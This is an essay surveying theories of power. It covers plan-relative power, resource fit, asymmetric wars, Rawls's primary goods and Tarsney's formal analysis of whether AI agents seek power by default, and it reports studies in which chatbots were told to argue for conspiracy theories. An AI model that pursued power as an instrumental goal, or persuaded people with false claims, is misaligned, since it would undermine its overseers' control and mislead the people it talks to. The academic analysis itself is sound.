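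One argument in the essay could favour concentrating power in a single good decision-maker. Suppose the future goes well only if humanity handles two separate problems well. If two people each handle one problem, and each has an independent 50% chance of success, both problems go well 25% of the time. Now suppose one person handles both, with a 45% chance of being the sort of person who gets both right. Otherwise, they get both wrong. This person is slightly worse at each problem but much more likely to solve both. The argument depends on partial success being worth little and on one person's successes being unusually correlated.

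Forethought also gives reasons against seeking power for the actors one favours. Other people will resist an attempt to take a larger share for one's own values, and will more readily support something that benefits them too. People who gain power may use it less nobly than they now expect, and they may be wrong about who the responsible actors are, especially if they choose themselves. This is a serious problem for the threshold approach, because anyone who decides whom to strengthen also has a plan, which may be harmful. The essay does not reject seeking influence, since abolitionists and women's suffrage campaigners needed to do so for decades. But it favours empowering people other than oneself, spreading power more widely and gaining influence in ways that work better for people who are right, such as public argument.

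In the interview *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests an approach that depends less on picking the right people. Because nobody can foresee which decisions will matter most in a century, or who will make them, he would encourage certain qualities very widely, so that whoever makes those decisions is more likely to care about the truth, want to do good and think clearly. Koehler objects that if we are so uncertain about which actions are good, we may be no better at identifying virtues. Cotton-Barratt replies that he doesn't want a final list and is trying to pass the problem on to people who will be better placed to solve it.

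## Why one resource helps some plans more than others

In their footnote on plans, Aird and Shovelain say that the same resource can affect actors' power differently because it suits some plans better than others. They say the same of intelligence. For instance, knowing which global problems matter most adds more to the intelligence of someone who wants to benefit the world than to that of someone who wants to get rich.

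Suppose a doctor is trying to get a new drug through a clinical trial, and a candidate is trying to win a local election. The table shows invented figures for their chances of success at the start, and then with either a large sum of money or a loyal following of a few hundred people.

| | Drug trial | Local election |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| With the money | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| With the following | 0.15 | 0.8 |

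Money adds 0.5 to the doctor's chance of success but only 0.1 to the candidate's, so the same gift raises the doctor's plan-relative power much more. A following helps the candidate more, adding 0.4 to the candidate's chance and 0.05 to the doctor's.

Asking which resource gives more power overall makes sense if one actor has both plans, or if a donor doesn't know which plan the recipient will adopt. The answer then depends on how much weight each plan gets. If w is the weight on the election, the average gain from a resource is

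(1 − w) × (gain in the trial) + w × (gain in the election).

With equal weights, money adds 0.30 and followers add 0.225. With three quarters of the weight on the election, money adds 0.20 and followers add 0.3125. They add the same amount when the election's weight, w, is 0.6. Formal measures that average over goals also require someone to choose such weights.

The ranking also depends on measuring gains as differences in the chance of success, as Dahl did. Differences are the better measure for an actor who cares how often its plans succeed, because going from 0.4 to 0.8 matters much more to it than going from 0.01 to 0.06, even though the second is a sixfold gain. Averaging ratios instead would put money ahead with either set of weights, because money makes the trial six times as likely to succeed.

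### Where the difference comes from

Most plans need several things at once, and more of one may do little while another is missing. The doctor has a promising compound and patients willing to enrol, and lacks only the money to pay for the trial. The candidate can already afford leaflets but has nobody to deliver them, so more money would mostly buy leaflets that go undelivered. How much a resource helps therefore depends on what the actor already has, and more money might add nothing even to the doctor's plan once the trial is fully funded.

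A resource can also be unsuited to the task. Several hundred supporters can knock on doors, but they can't tell the doctor whether the drug damages the liver. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin uses poor fit to explain what he calls "the paradox of unrealized power", the frequent failure of predictions that the side with more resources will get its way. He suggests that the analyst made a mistake by counting resources unsuited to the contest, whereas commentators often say that the losing side lacked the skill or the will to use what it had. It is as if the loser had a great bridge hand but was playing poker. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons may help a country deter a nuclear attack, but they were little use to the United States for a quick rescue of the *Pueblo*, a naval ship that North Korea captured in 1968.

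A resource that doesn't suit a plan can even make the plan less likely to succeed. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. In the invented example, a following with a reputation for violence might lower the candidate's chance below 0.4.

Some resources are more fungible than others, meaning that they have more uses or are easier to exchange for something else. Baldwin would expect money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high, and hula hoops to rank low. The owner of an oil field has little trouble converting it into a factory, but a government that can deter an atomic attack can't trade that ability for leadership of the developing world. Baldwin thinks that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money, and that students of international politics tend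 to forget this. He wants them to specify who is trying to get whom to do what before they count anyone's resources. He compares them to an architect, who can better judge whether there are enough materials after deciding whether to build a birdhouse or a cathedral.

However, whenever a strong country loses, someone can say afterwards that its strengths were a poor fit for that contest. This explanation is informative only if it comes with a rule, stated in advance, about which resources suit which tasks.

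Two actors with the same plan and the same resource can get different results because one is less able to convert the resource into what the plan requires. The economist Amartya Sen made this point about well-being in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). How much nourishment people get from the same amount of bread depends on their metabolism and on whether they are pregnant or have parasites. A bicycle doesn't provide transport for someone whose legs are paralysed. Sen concluded that comparing people's goods or incomes is a poor way to compare what they are able to do and be. Comparing resources is a poor way to compare power for the same reason. A doctor who has run clinical trials will probably get more out of a research budget than one who hasn't. But Sen's cases differ from that of the bad card player, because the person who can't ride the bicycle has made no mistake and doesn't lack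 the will.

In *On power and empowerment*, Felicia Pratto (2015) describes an actor as empowered when its goals can be fulfilled, which depends on whether its capacities match what the environment makes possible. A skilled stonemason can't build a wall without stones. Rocks too heavy to lift don't help unless the mason becomes stronger or somebody breaks them up. Pratto also asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He had gold and could hire an army, but she can fly because she lives after the invention of aircraft. She argues that theories defining power as a relation between people can't be used to compare the two, because she and Montezuma have no relationship.

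One problem with measuring power against an actor's own goals is that people could gain power by wanting less. A prisoner who no longer hoped to leave would count as more powerful than one who still did. Pratto partly avoids this by treating survival as the fundamental goal of all living things and well-being as an absolute standard, but then the measure no longer depends only on what the actor wants. Aird and Shovelain's definition has a similar problem, because an actor who swaps an ambitious plan for an easy one needs less to carry it out.

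These explanations overlap. One could say the mason with the heavy rocks lacks a crane, has the wrong stones or is too weak. The choice of explanation matters mainly because each suggests a different remedy, and buying smaller stones may be much cheaper than hiring a crane.

Finally, a resource may come with constraints on its use, which reduce an actor's power only to the extent that the actor might want to do what they forbid. Suppose the money in the example is a grant that the recipient may spend only on medical research. It still raises the trial's chance of success to 0.6, so it is as useful to the doctor as unrestricted money, but it doesn't help with the election. With equal weights on the two plans, the average gain falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and with three quarters of the weight on the election, it falls from 0.20 to 0.125.

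### When the larger army loses

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft proposes the kind of rule that Baldwin's explanation needs, one that predicts when a much larger army will win.

He took wars fought between 1800 and 1998, mostly from a standard data set called the Correlates of War. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because strong states have other commitments, and kept the wars in which the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure (ten times before halving). The weaker side won nearly 30% of the 197 such wars listed in his appendix, and its share of victories rose over time.

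Arreguín-Toft explains this by how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by attacking its army or blocking its advance, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weak side does the latter through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, for example by murdering civilians. He predicts that the strong side will win quickly when both sides take the same approach, because nothing then offsets its advantage. When the approaches differ, he expects the war to drag on until the strong side gives up.

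| | Same approach | Opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Wars won by the strong side | 76% | 37% |
| Average length | 2.69 years | 4.86 years |

Wars with opposite approaches also became more common, rising from 5.9% of the unequal wars in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998.

Arreguín-Toft's main example is Vietnam, where he puts the power of the United States and its allies at about 53 times that of North Vietnam. American forces usually destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in pitched battles. They did much worse with large search operations against guerrillas, and their bombing of the North failed to break its will. Arreguín-Toft observes that forces, equipment and training "are not fungible". The United States had built its army to fight a land war in Europe and couldn't easily adapt it to the jungle, whereas North Vietnam could use both a conventional army and a guerrilla force. Like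 the bridge hand in Baldwin's analogy, much of the American army's strength was useful only in the kind of contest it suited, which in Vietnam meant pitched battles.

The percentages make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The two sides took opposite approaches in only 22 of the wars in the appendix, and the strong side failed to win 14 of them. Recoding three of those 14 as wins for the strong side would lower the weak side's success rate to half. The strong side also failed to win about 35 wars in the appendix in which both sides took the same approach, so most of the upsets happened in the kind of war that was supposed to favour the strong.

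Some of the coding is questionable too. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. Where a war involved several strategies, he uses the final combination or an average. In a footnote he says he coded Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but the appendix lists it as one of the same approach. He counts a bombing campaign that accepts civilian deaths as barbarism only if it continued after damage assessments had cast considerable doubt on its effectiveness. He expects the strong side to lose when it uses barbarism against a conventional defence, so this definition builds in some of the failure he predicts. More than twenty wars have no coded strategy, partly because records of civil and colonial wars are poor.

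Mark Souva (2007), reviewing the book-length version of *How the Weak Win Wars*, adds that armies don't choose their strategies at random. The choice probably depends on geography, technology, the type of regime and the leader, and these may affect who wins in other ways. For example, Arreguín-Toft says that guerrilla warfare requires a refuge and a supportive population. Both would help a weak army whatever strategy it chose. Souva also complains that the combined figures don't show how often guerrilla warfare fails.

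The study gives some support to the view that how useful an army is depends on the kind of war, but it can't show how much strategy matters by itself. The materially stronger side is still a fair first guess for the winner, since it won about 70% of the time.

### Resources that favour some aims

In a comment on Aird and Shovelain's essay, Carl Shulman worries that people tend to use the word "power" for a fairly flexible ability to pursue varied goals, whether good or bad, wisely or foolishly. This ability can be called flexible power. He argues that many resources help with some goals much more than with others, or help competent people more than incompetent ones.

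His first example is science, where norms of rigorous, reproducible research bring prestige to scientists who achieve real results. The same norms make it harder for those scientists to use their prestige to push claims based on p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the ones that look significant). Similarly, democracy gives power to people who are likely to win elections, but pressures them to act in ways the public approves of. A charity evaluator such as GiveWell may gain a lot of influence over donors, but it couldn't get most of them to give to charities that had failed in large randomised trials.

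Shulman concludes that altruists should give special weight to tools that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. Flexible power is of more interest to selfish actors and to those whose aims would hold up less well where correct views are favoured. Stefan Schubert replied that one could create structures, norms and practices that enable anyone to do good effectively, perhaps in addition to giving flexible power to supposedly benevolent and intelligent actors. This would make it less important to judge who is benevolent.

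Aird agreed with Shulman. He thought the essay's definition already covered the point technically, since a tool that helps good plans more than bad ones gives benevolent actors more power than malevolent ones, but he conceded that the essay had not made this explicit. He also accepted that it may often be more useful to look at the tool than at the actors who would receive it. Another reader, writing as Halffull, had asked how easily people could use a tool for good purposes compared with bad ones, and how likely it was to spread from benevolent actors to malevolent ones.

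The toy model from the previous section shows why Shulman's point matters in practice. It gave helpful and harmful plans the same chance of success. Now let the chances differ, with g for helpful plans and h for harmful ones, while p is still the probability that a well-meaning actor picks a helpful plan. The expected value is

p × g − (1 − p) × h.

With p at 0.4 and both g and h at 0.5, this is −0.1, as before. Flexible power raises g and h together, which makes the value more negative. But a resource that raised g to 0.9 and h only to 0.55 would bring the value to 0.36 − 0.33 = 0.03. The actor would do more good than harm on average, although it would still pick harmful plans more often than helpful ones. So Aird and Shovelain's warning about giving power to misguided actors applies mainly to flexible power.

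Some of Shulman's examples are more convincing than others. Elections favour aims that voters approve of, but those aims may be bad for people who can't vote, including future generations. People can also misuse prestige that they earned honestly. A physicist famous for a sound result could lend her name to a worthless diet book, whose readers may never hear from a nutritionist. GiveWell's influence is more constrained, as long as its donors keep checking the evidence.

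### Whether argument favours the truth

The footnote on plans also refers to "asymmetric weapons", which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017) as weapons that are stronger in the hands of the good side than the bad side. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric. A punch, for example, hurts just as much whoever throws it. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in ideal conditions, because the side that is right can offer better evidence. People who rely on symmetric weapons win only if they happen to be stronger, whether or not they are right.

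If Alexander is right, the same persuader should do better arguing for a true claim than for a false one. This is hard to test with human persuaders, who have opinions of their own, but researchers can tell a chatbot to argue for either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

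The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard version of the model gave similar results. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than those against them. But large changes in belief were more common with the debunking chatbot, which moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for the chatbot that promoted the theories.

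*Just the Facts* (2026) suggests that the chatbots succeeded, at least in debunking, through factual evidence and arguments rather than through charm or apparent authority, which would have made them poor tests of rational argument. Halving the length of the chatbot's replies or telling participants that it was trying to persuade them did not remove the effect. Only telling the chatbot to persuade without factual evidence and arguments weakened it substantially. But statements that merely look like evidence may work in the same way. In Costello and colleagues' first study, 26.5% of the chatbot's checkable claims in support of a conspiracy theory were false, and participants couldn't easily check them during the conversation.

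False claims don't necessarily make a chatbot more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 29.7% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with 16.0% on average. But these set-ups also produced many more claims, and after controlling for the total number, the paper found no evidence that inaccurate claims added persuasion. So a persuader may gain little by lying when accurate evidence is available, but one whose conclusion is false has less of that evidence to use.

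An accuracy rule should therefore make the wrong side less persuasive, and it did. When Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. Part of this gap arose because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In cases where the model would have complied with either instruction, debunking changed belief by about 3 points more than promoting the theory did. The chatbot could still mislead under the rule by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

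Another study with newer models found a much larger asymmetry in what people were willing to share. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations promoting the theory raised it by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, even though most of the models shifted private beliefs by about the same amount in either direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, debunking's advantage comes partly from a social norm, which fits Shulman's view of scientific norms.

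The listener's knowledge also matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. In the first two experiments, the last discussion was about a question the participant had been very unsure of, and true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In the first experiment, the AI adviser persuaded people 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, not a significant difference.

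True answers were more persuasive than false ones when participants had been confident. In the opening discussions of the same two experiments, the AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In a later experiment with confident participants, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while the GPT-5 model succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap for GPT-5 was only marginally significant, but it was also not significantly smaller than the gap for humans. A likely explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something that exposes a bad argument, unlike people who are guessing.

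The advantage also seems to require discussion. In an experiment where some participants never learned the correct answers, the AI adviser persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it stated its answer without giving reasons, the figures were 25% and 32%. That comparison was exploratory, but it supports Alexander's claim that argument can favour the truth, as long as the listener can judge it.

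Jones and colleagues also tested how an adviser's record affects its power to persuade. After four discussions, the AI adviser argued for a false answer to the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after each discussion, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 21%, while one that had always been right persuaded 67%. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that was not significant. Feedback therefore took power away from unreliable advisers, as Shulman would hope, but an adviser that had earned trust by being right could use that trust to persuade people of a false answer.

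## Whether any resource helps with every plan

In the example of the drug trial and the election, money helped both the doctor and the candidate, though it helped the doctor far more. This suggests that we could define power without naming anyone's plan, as whatever helps with nearly all plans. We could then compare actors who want different things, and we might be able to predict what an actor will try to get even if we don't know its goals.

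Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on the danger that AI systems might seek power uses the word in roughly this sense, to mean the kind of thing that helps many different agents with many different objectives in a particular environment. The environment matters because an axe is useful on an uninhabited island, while money is not. How much power a resource gives someone can depend on whether we use Carlsmith's definition or Aird and Shovelain's. The only key to a cellar may be exactly what one actor's plan requires, so it adds a lot to that actor's plan-relative power, but it adds little in Carlsmith's sense because it helps with hardly any other plan. A large following would give a hermit more power in Carlsmith's sense even if all he wants is solitude.

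This leaves open whether a resource that helps with most plans might hinder a few. Philosophers have debated this question mainly in work on justice.

### Primary goods

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book from 1971, proposes a list of things that he expects to help with any plan of life. He wants to compare how well a society treats different people without measuring their happiness or deciding whose way of life is best. So he compares their shares of "primary goods", which he defines as things a rational person wants "whatever else he wants". People with more of these goods can generally expect more success in carrying out their intentions, whatever those are. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Primary goods, social*, give Rawls's list of the kinds that depend on social institutions:

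- basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and association
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation
- the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect

Most of the items on this list could also be listed as sources of flexible power. But Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, notes that Rawls also recognises natural primary goods, including health, imagination and intelligence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to separate power from intelligence with a definition that doesn't mention plans. Intelligence helps with nearly every plan, so one must either exclude it by stipulation, as Aird and Shovelain do, or accept it as a kind of power, as Hobbes did.

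Rawls needs primary goods for a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents or what they value in life. This leaves them with nothing to aim at, so Rawls has them aim at a larger share of primary goods. Kis points out that this is rational only if having more of these goods won't conflict with anything that someone turns out to care about more. He also asks whether everyone would want the same mix. A monk and a merchant might both have a use for money and freedom of conscience but disagree about how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

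Rawls mostly avoids weighing the goods against each other. He gives the basic liberties priority over the rest and then needs weights only for the worst-off group, and he admits that these weights rest on intuition. He also doesn't measure what people achieve with their goods, because he thinks people could agree publicly on a measure of the means that everyone normally needs, but not on a measure of how well their plans succeed. And he assumes that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within a normal range, which sets aside cases like Sen's would-be cyclist with paralysed legs.

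More of a primary good might not help a plan, even if it does no harm. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* compares primary goods, on one reading of Rawls, to climbing boots. Someone who wants to climb a particular mountain needs one pair, and a second adds nothing. The essay objects that most life plans can go somewhat better or worse, rather than simply succeeding or failing as a saint's pursuit of salvation does. Still, some plans reach a point where more resources don't help, so it seems safer to claim that extra money rarely hurts than that it always helps.

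In 1973, Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel denied even the weaker claim. Piper summarises both arguments in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz argued that if the people behind the veil prefer more primary goods to fewer, they will help to create a society whose members prefer more wealth to less. One of them might then discover that she is a socialist and find that society unacceptable. Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic ways of life over those that depend on relations between people. People who chose principles on this basis might commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

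A socialist can give away money she doesn't want, but she can't opt out of the design of a whole society in the same way. Kis compares an order built on private property, markets and voluntary associations with one built on overlapping claims to the same resources, duties to particular relatives and neighbours, and communities into which people are born. Incomes will probably grow faster in the first, so someone who ranks the two by primary goods will favour it. But giving away her salary would not let a person who wanted the second order live in a village where neighbours share their land.

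So the objection is stronger against Rawls's use of primary goods than against a definition of one actor's power, but it still has some force against the definition. If a villager inherits a fortune, her neighbours may stop bringing her part of their harvest, and they may not start again after she gives the fortune away. Even where money does no harm, it helps much more with getting a private library than with building a close-knit community.

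Rawls replied by changing the definition of primary goods. In the preface to the revised edition, he calls his first account of them a serious weakness because it left unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of the facts of human psychology or because of a moral ideal of the person. He settles on the moral ideal, and defines primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate in society over a whole life, rather than what they prefer. Such citizens have an interest in developing two capacities, one for a sense of justice and the other for forming, revising and pursuing a view of what is good. Rawls doesn't mention Nagel or Schwartz here, but the change gives up much of what they attacked. He went on to argue that citizens' aims need only be partly alike, so long as pursuing them takes roughly the same liberties, opportunities and all-purpose means.

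This may be good enough for a theory of justice, but it is no use for measuring power, because an invading army has plenty of power even though its soldiers aren't cooperating citizens. What citizens need to cooperate fairly may also be quite different from what helps each of them carry out their own plans.

### Everything another can do, and more

In 1938, Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects, rather than starting from a list of resources. If two men have similar desires, and the first achieves everything the second does and more, the first has more power. But Russell saw no exact way to compare them when each achieves something the other does not. If two artists both want to paint good pictures and become rich, and one paints good pictures while the other becomes rich, there is no way to tell which has more power. Russell thought one could still say roughly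 that a person who achieves many intended effects has more power than a person who achieves few. Even this depends on how one counts effects, since becoming rich could count as one effect or as a thousand separate purchases.

Taken literally, Russell's definition commits the exercise fallacy, because it measures what people achieve. Measuring what each person could achieve would fix this, but the definition would still require the two people to have similar desires, so we can't use it when we don't know what they want.

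Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal version that drops this condition. He examines the claim that power is a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning it is useful for a very wide range of ultimate goals. Some researchers use this claim to argue that capable AI agents would seek power by default. Tarsney thinks the claim contains some truth and examines how much we can predict from it.

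Tarsney starts from a finite set of at least three possible outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and a utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the agent. He assumes that agents always choose the available lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Let L(X) be the set of all lotteries that an agent could still bring about after taking option X. Tarsney then defines two ways in which option X can give an agent more power than option Y.

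**Inclusion:** L(Y) ⊂ L(X). Every lottery available after Y is also available after X, and X makes at least one more available.

**Interiority** means that L(Y) ⊂ int L(X), where "int" is the interior of a set, without its boundary. An agent who took X could get any lottery available after Y, and could also shift a little of that lottery's probability from any outcome to any other.

Suppose a club fills a post by drawing lots, and one member can influence the odds. Ann has a 1/2 chance, and Ben and Cora have 1/4 each. Under option Y, the member can only leave these odds alone. Under option X, she can leave them alone or swap Ann's chance with Ben's, so X gives her more power by inclusion. She gains from X if she prefers Ben, and she loses nothing if she prefers Ann, because she can leave the odds as they are.

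To illustrate interiority, suppose all three candidates start with a chance of 1/3. X lets the member raise any one candidate's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/4 each. Any member who is not indifferent among all three gains from X, whichever candidate she likes best.

Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals by picking the agent's utility function at random, under three conditions. First, swapping the values of any two outcomes must leave a utility function as likely as before, so that the method favours no outcome in advance. Second, the method must not rule out any range of utility functions. Third, there must be no chance of picking a utility function that assigns all outcomes equal value, since an agent with that function has no real goals. Any random method that meets these conditions will do.

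Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that gives more power by inclusion. This isn't certain, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries, and then it picks at random. If ties between Ann and Ben have probability zero, half of all members prefer Ben and take X. The other half toss a coin, so the probability of X is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. With interiority, the agent chooses the more powerful option with probability 1, because some small shift of probability always improves on the best it could get from the less powerful option.

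Neither relation ranks Russell's artists, because each artist can do something the other can't. Tarsney tries a looser version that ignores which outcomes an agent can bring about. X gives more power than Y in this sense if relabelling the outcomes could make L(X) include all of L(Y) and more. An artist who can only become rich then has as much power as one who can only paint well. But the looser relation predicts less. Suppose option Y gives Ann 1/2, Ben 1/3 and Cora 1/6. Option X lets the member choose between two lotteries, which give Ann, Ben and Cora either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If Ann and Ben exchanged names, X would offer everything Y does and more. Yet everyone who prefers Ann to Ben takes Y and everyone who prefers Ben to Ann takes X, so an agent with unknown goals is equally likely to take either. Tarsney recovers a prediction by combining relabelling with interiority.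 Such an agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful option.

### A veto or a boost

All these relations leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that, however power is defined, no complete ranking of options by power can predict agents' choices if we know nothing about their goals beyond his three conditions.

Suppose a fourth candidate, Dev, joins the club's draw. Option A is a veto, which lets the member remove one candidate and leaves the other three with equal chances. Option B is a boost, which lets her raise one candidate's chance to 1/2 and leaves the other three with 1/6 each. The table shows the highest expected utility that three kinds of member can get if a candidate they want is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

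| The member wants | A (veto) | B (boost) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone but one candidate | 1 | 5/6 |
| Either of two candidates | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Only one candidate | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A member who would be content with anyone but Dev can guarantee a good result by removing him, whereas boosting someone else leaves Dev with a 1/6 chance. A member who wants only Ann gets her with probability 1/3 by removing someone else and 1/2 by boosting her. Tarsney describes the first kind of agent as easy to please and the second as hard to please. The two options tie in the middle row, which is not part of his proof.

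More generally, suppose a member values the four candidates at a, b, c and d, from best to worst. The veto is worth (a + b + c)/3 to her and the boost is worth a/2 + (b + c + d)/6. Subtracting the second from the first gives

[(b + c) − (a + d)]/6.

So she should take the veto if the two middle candidates together are worth more to her than the best and worst together, and the boost if they are worth less.

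Two large populations of members could both satisfy Tarsney's three conditions but make different choices. In the first, 99% are content with any candidate but one, and each of the four candidates is equally likely to be the unwanted one. In the second, 99% want only one candidate, again with equal chances for each. In both, the remaining 1% have every other possible pattern of preferences, without favouring any candidate overall. At least 99% of the first population will choose the veto, and at least 99% of the second will choose the boost.

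Any complete ranking is wrong about at least one of the two populations. Putting A above B is wrong about the second, putting B above A is wrong about the first, and ranking them equal is wrong about both. The same construction works with three or more outcomes.

Assuming more about what agents want can settle such cases. If each candidate's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, a member is equally likely to choose the veto or the boost, because replacing every value v with 1 − v turns each member who prefers the veto into one who prefers the boost. But the ranking then depends on an assumption about goals, as do the numerical measures that average over goals.

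The proof suggests that Russell's difficulty with the artists is unavoidable. In the club, nothing distinguishes the candidates in advance and both options treat them all alike, yet the options still can't be ranked. Preventing the worst outcome and promoting the best are different abilities, and how useful each is depends on how many outcomes an actor could accept. A small country that fears only invasion may reasonably prefer a veto in an alliance to a large share of the votes, while a country with one ambitious project may prefer the votes.

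### Useful by definition

J. Dmitri Gallow objected in 2024 that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then of course more of it is useful, and the claim is uninteresting for that reason. Carlsmith comes close to conceding this about his own usage when he writes, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". The objection also applies to plan-relative power, because if only resources that help with a plan count as power, it is uninformative to say that power helps with plans.

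Tarsney answers that Gallow discusses power relative to an agent's own ends, while the definitions of inclusion and interiority don't involve ends. He grants that his theorems about the two relations are elementary, but thinks they matter for two reasons.

One is that they concern what agents will give up for power, as well as which option they prefer when power is free. In the earlier draw with three candidates, the boost raises one candidate's chance from 1/3 to 1/2. Suppose a member who tries to get the boost has a probability p of ending up with the candidate she likes least, who is worth 0 to her. If she wants only Ann, she should take the risk if (1 − p)/2 is more than 1/3, which means p is below 1/3. If she is content with anyone but Cora, the boost raises her chance of success only from 2/3 to 3/4, so she should take the risk only if p is below 1/9. Under interiority, every agent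 with real preferences will run some risk for more power, but how much depends on its goals.

Tarsney's other reason is that the relations cover more specific things that people have called useful for almost any goal. Survival is one example, because a living agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Being alive therefore seems to make available every lottery that death does, and usually others. Free information is similar, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Resources such as money and energy might even satisfy interiority if they make an agent better at pursuing any end, although Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

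Even survival closes off some options. A martyr's death may win support that she could not have won by staying alive and doing nothing, so death offers her a lottery that survival doesn't. The schoolteacher with a billion dollars can do almost everything they could before, but can no longer live as someone nobody thinks to ask for money. By strict inclusion, the gift therefore did not increase the teacher's power. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever satisfy the two relations, since most choices close off something. He defends the relations as useful approximations, like economists' results about infinitely repeated games.

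This seems a fair defence, and Gallow is right that one can make power useful by definition. But people can still disagree about whether money, office or fame comes close enough to meeting the definition. That is a factual question, and the answer can differ between resources and between societies. Counting information as a source of power also blurs the line between power and intelligence again. Tarsney's agents always choose the best strategy open to them, so the theory doesn't cover an actor who has excellent options and picks a bad one, like the leader holding the map upside down.

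The ranking problem does not arise for absolute power, which in Tarsney's sense is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A club member who could appoint whomever she liked would get 1 in every row of the table, and no other option could be better for anyone. Near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose a member could give her choice a 97% chance and each of the others 1%. The three kinds of member would then get 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The first kind would still do slightly better with the veto, but whatever a member's preferences, she could lose at most 0.03 by choosing near-absolute power over another option.

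Tarsney concludes that an agent's appetite for power is easier to predict if the agent has a good chance of getting nearly all of it, unless its prospects are already very good without power or it would have to give up a great deal to get it. If future AI agents live in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky, he expects the theory to be much less informative about them. People who seek power often lose a quiet private life, for example. Some agents may also dislike seeking power in itself, as Schwartz's socialist might dislike accumulating wealth. If such aversions can be strong enough, no goal is certain to attract every agent. Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to like power as to dislike it, so on balance the agent might still lean towards having more.

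One person's absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of meek friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one proposed something else, the others would go along. Each friend can get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring, one friend could be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't prevent it.

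## Measures of power that average over goals

Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of options by power suits every population of actors, so anyone quantifying flexible power has to assume something about goals. Some AI researchers do this by listing the goals an actor might have, working out how well it could achieve each, and combining the results. An older measure, empowerment, leaves goals out and counts how many different things the actor can make happen. The measures also rest on different assumptions about what the actor knows, so learning a fact makes someone more powerful under some measures but not others.

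### The average best result

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call their measure POWER. Their agent moves between states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. A goal is a reward function, which assigns every state a number for how good it is to be there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later.

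For a state s and a goal R, let V*(s, R) be the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect, starting from s. Then

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over goals of [V*(s, R) − R(s)].

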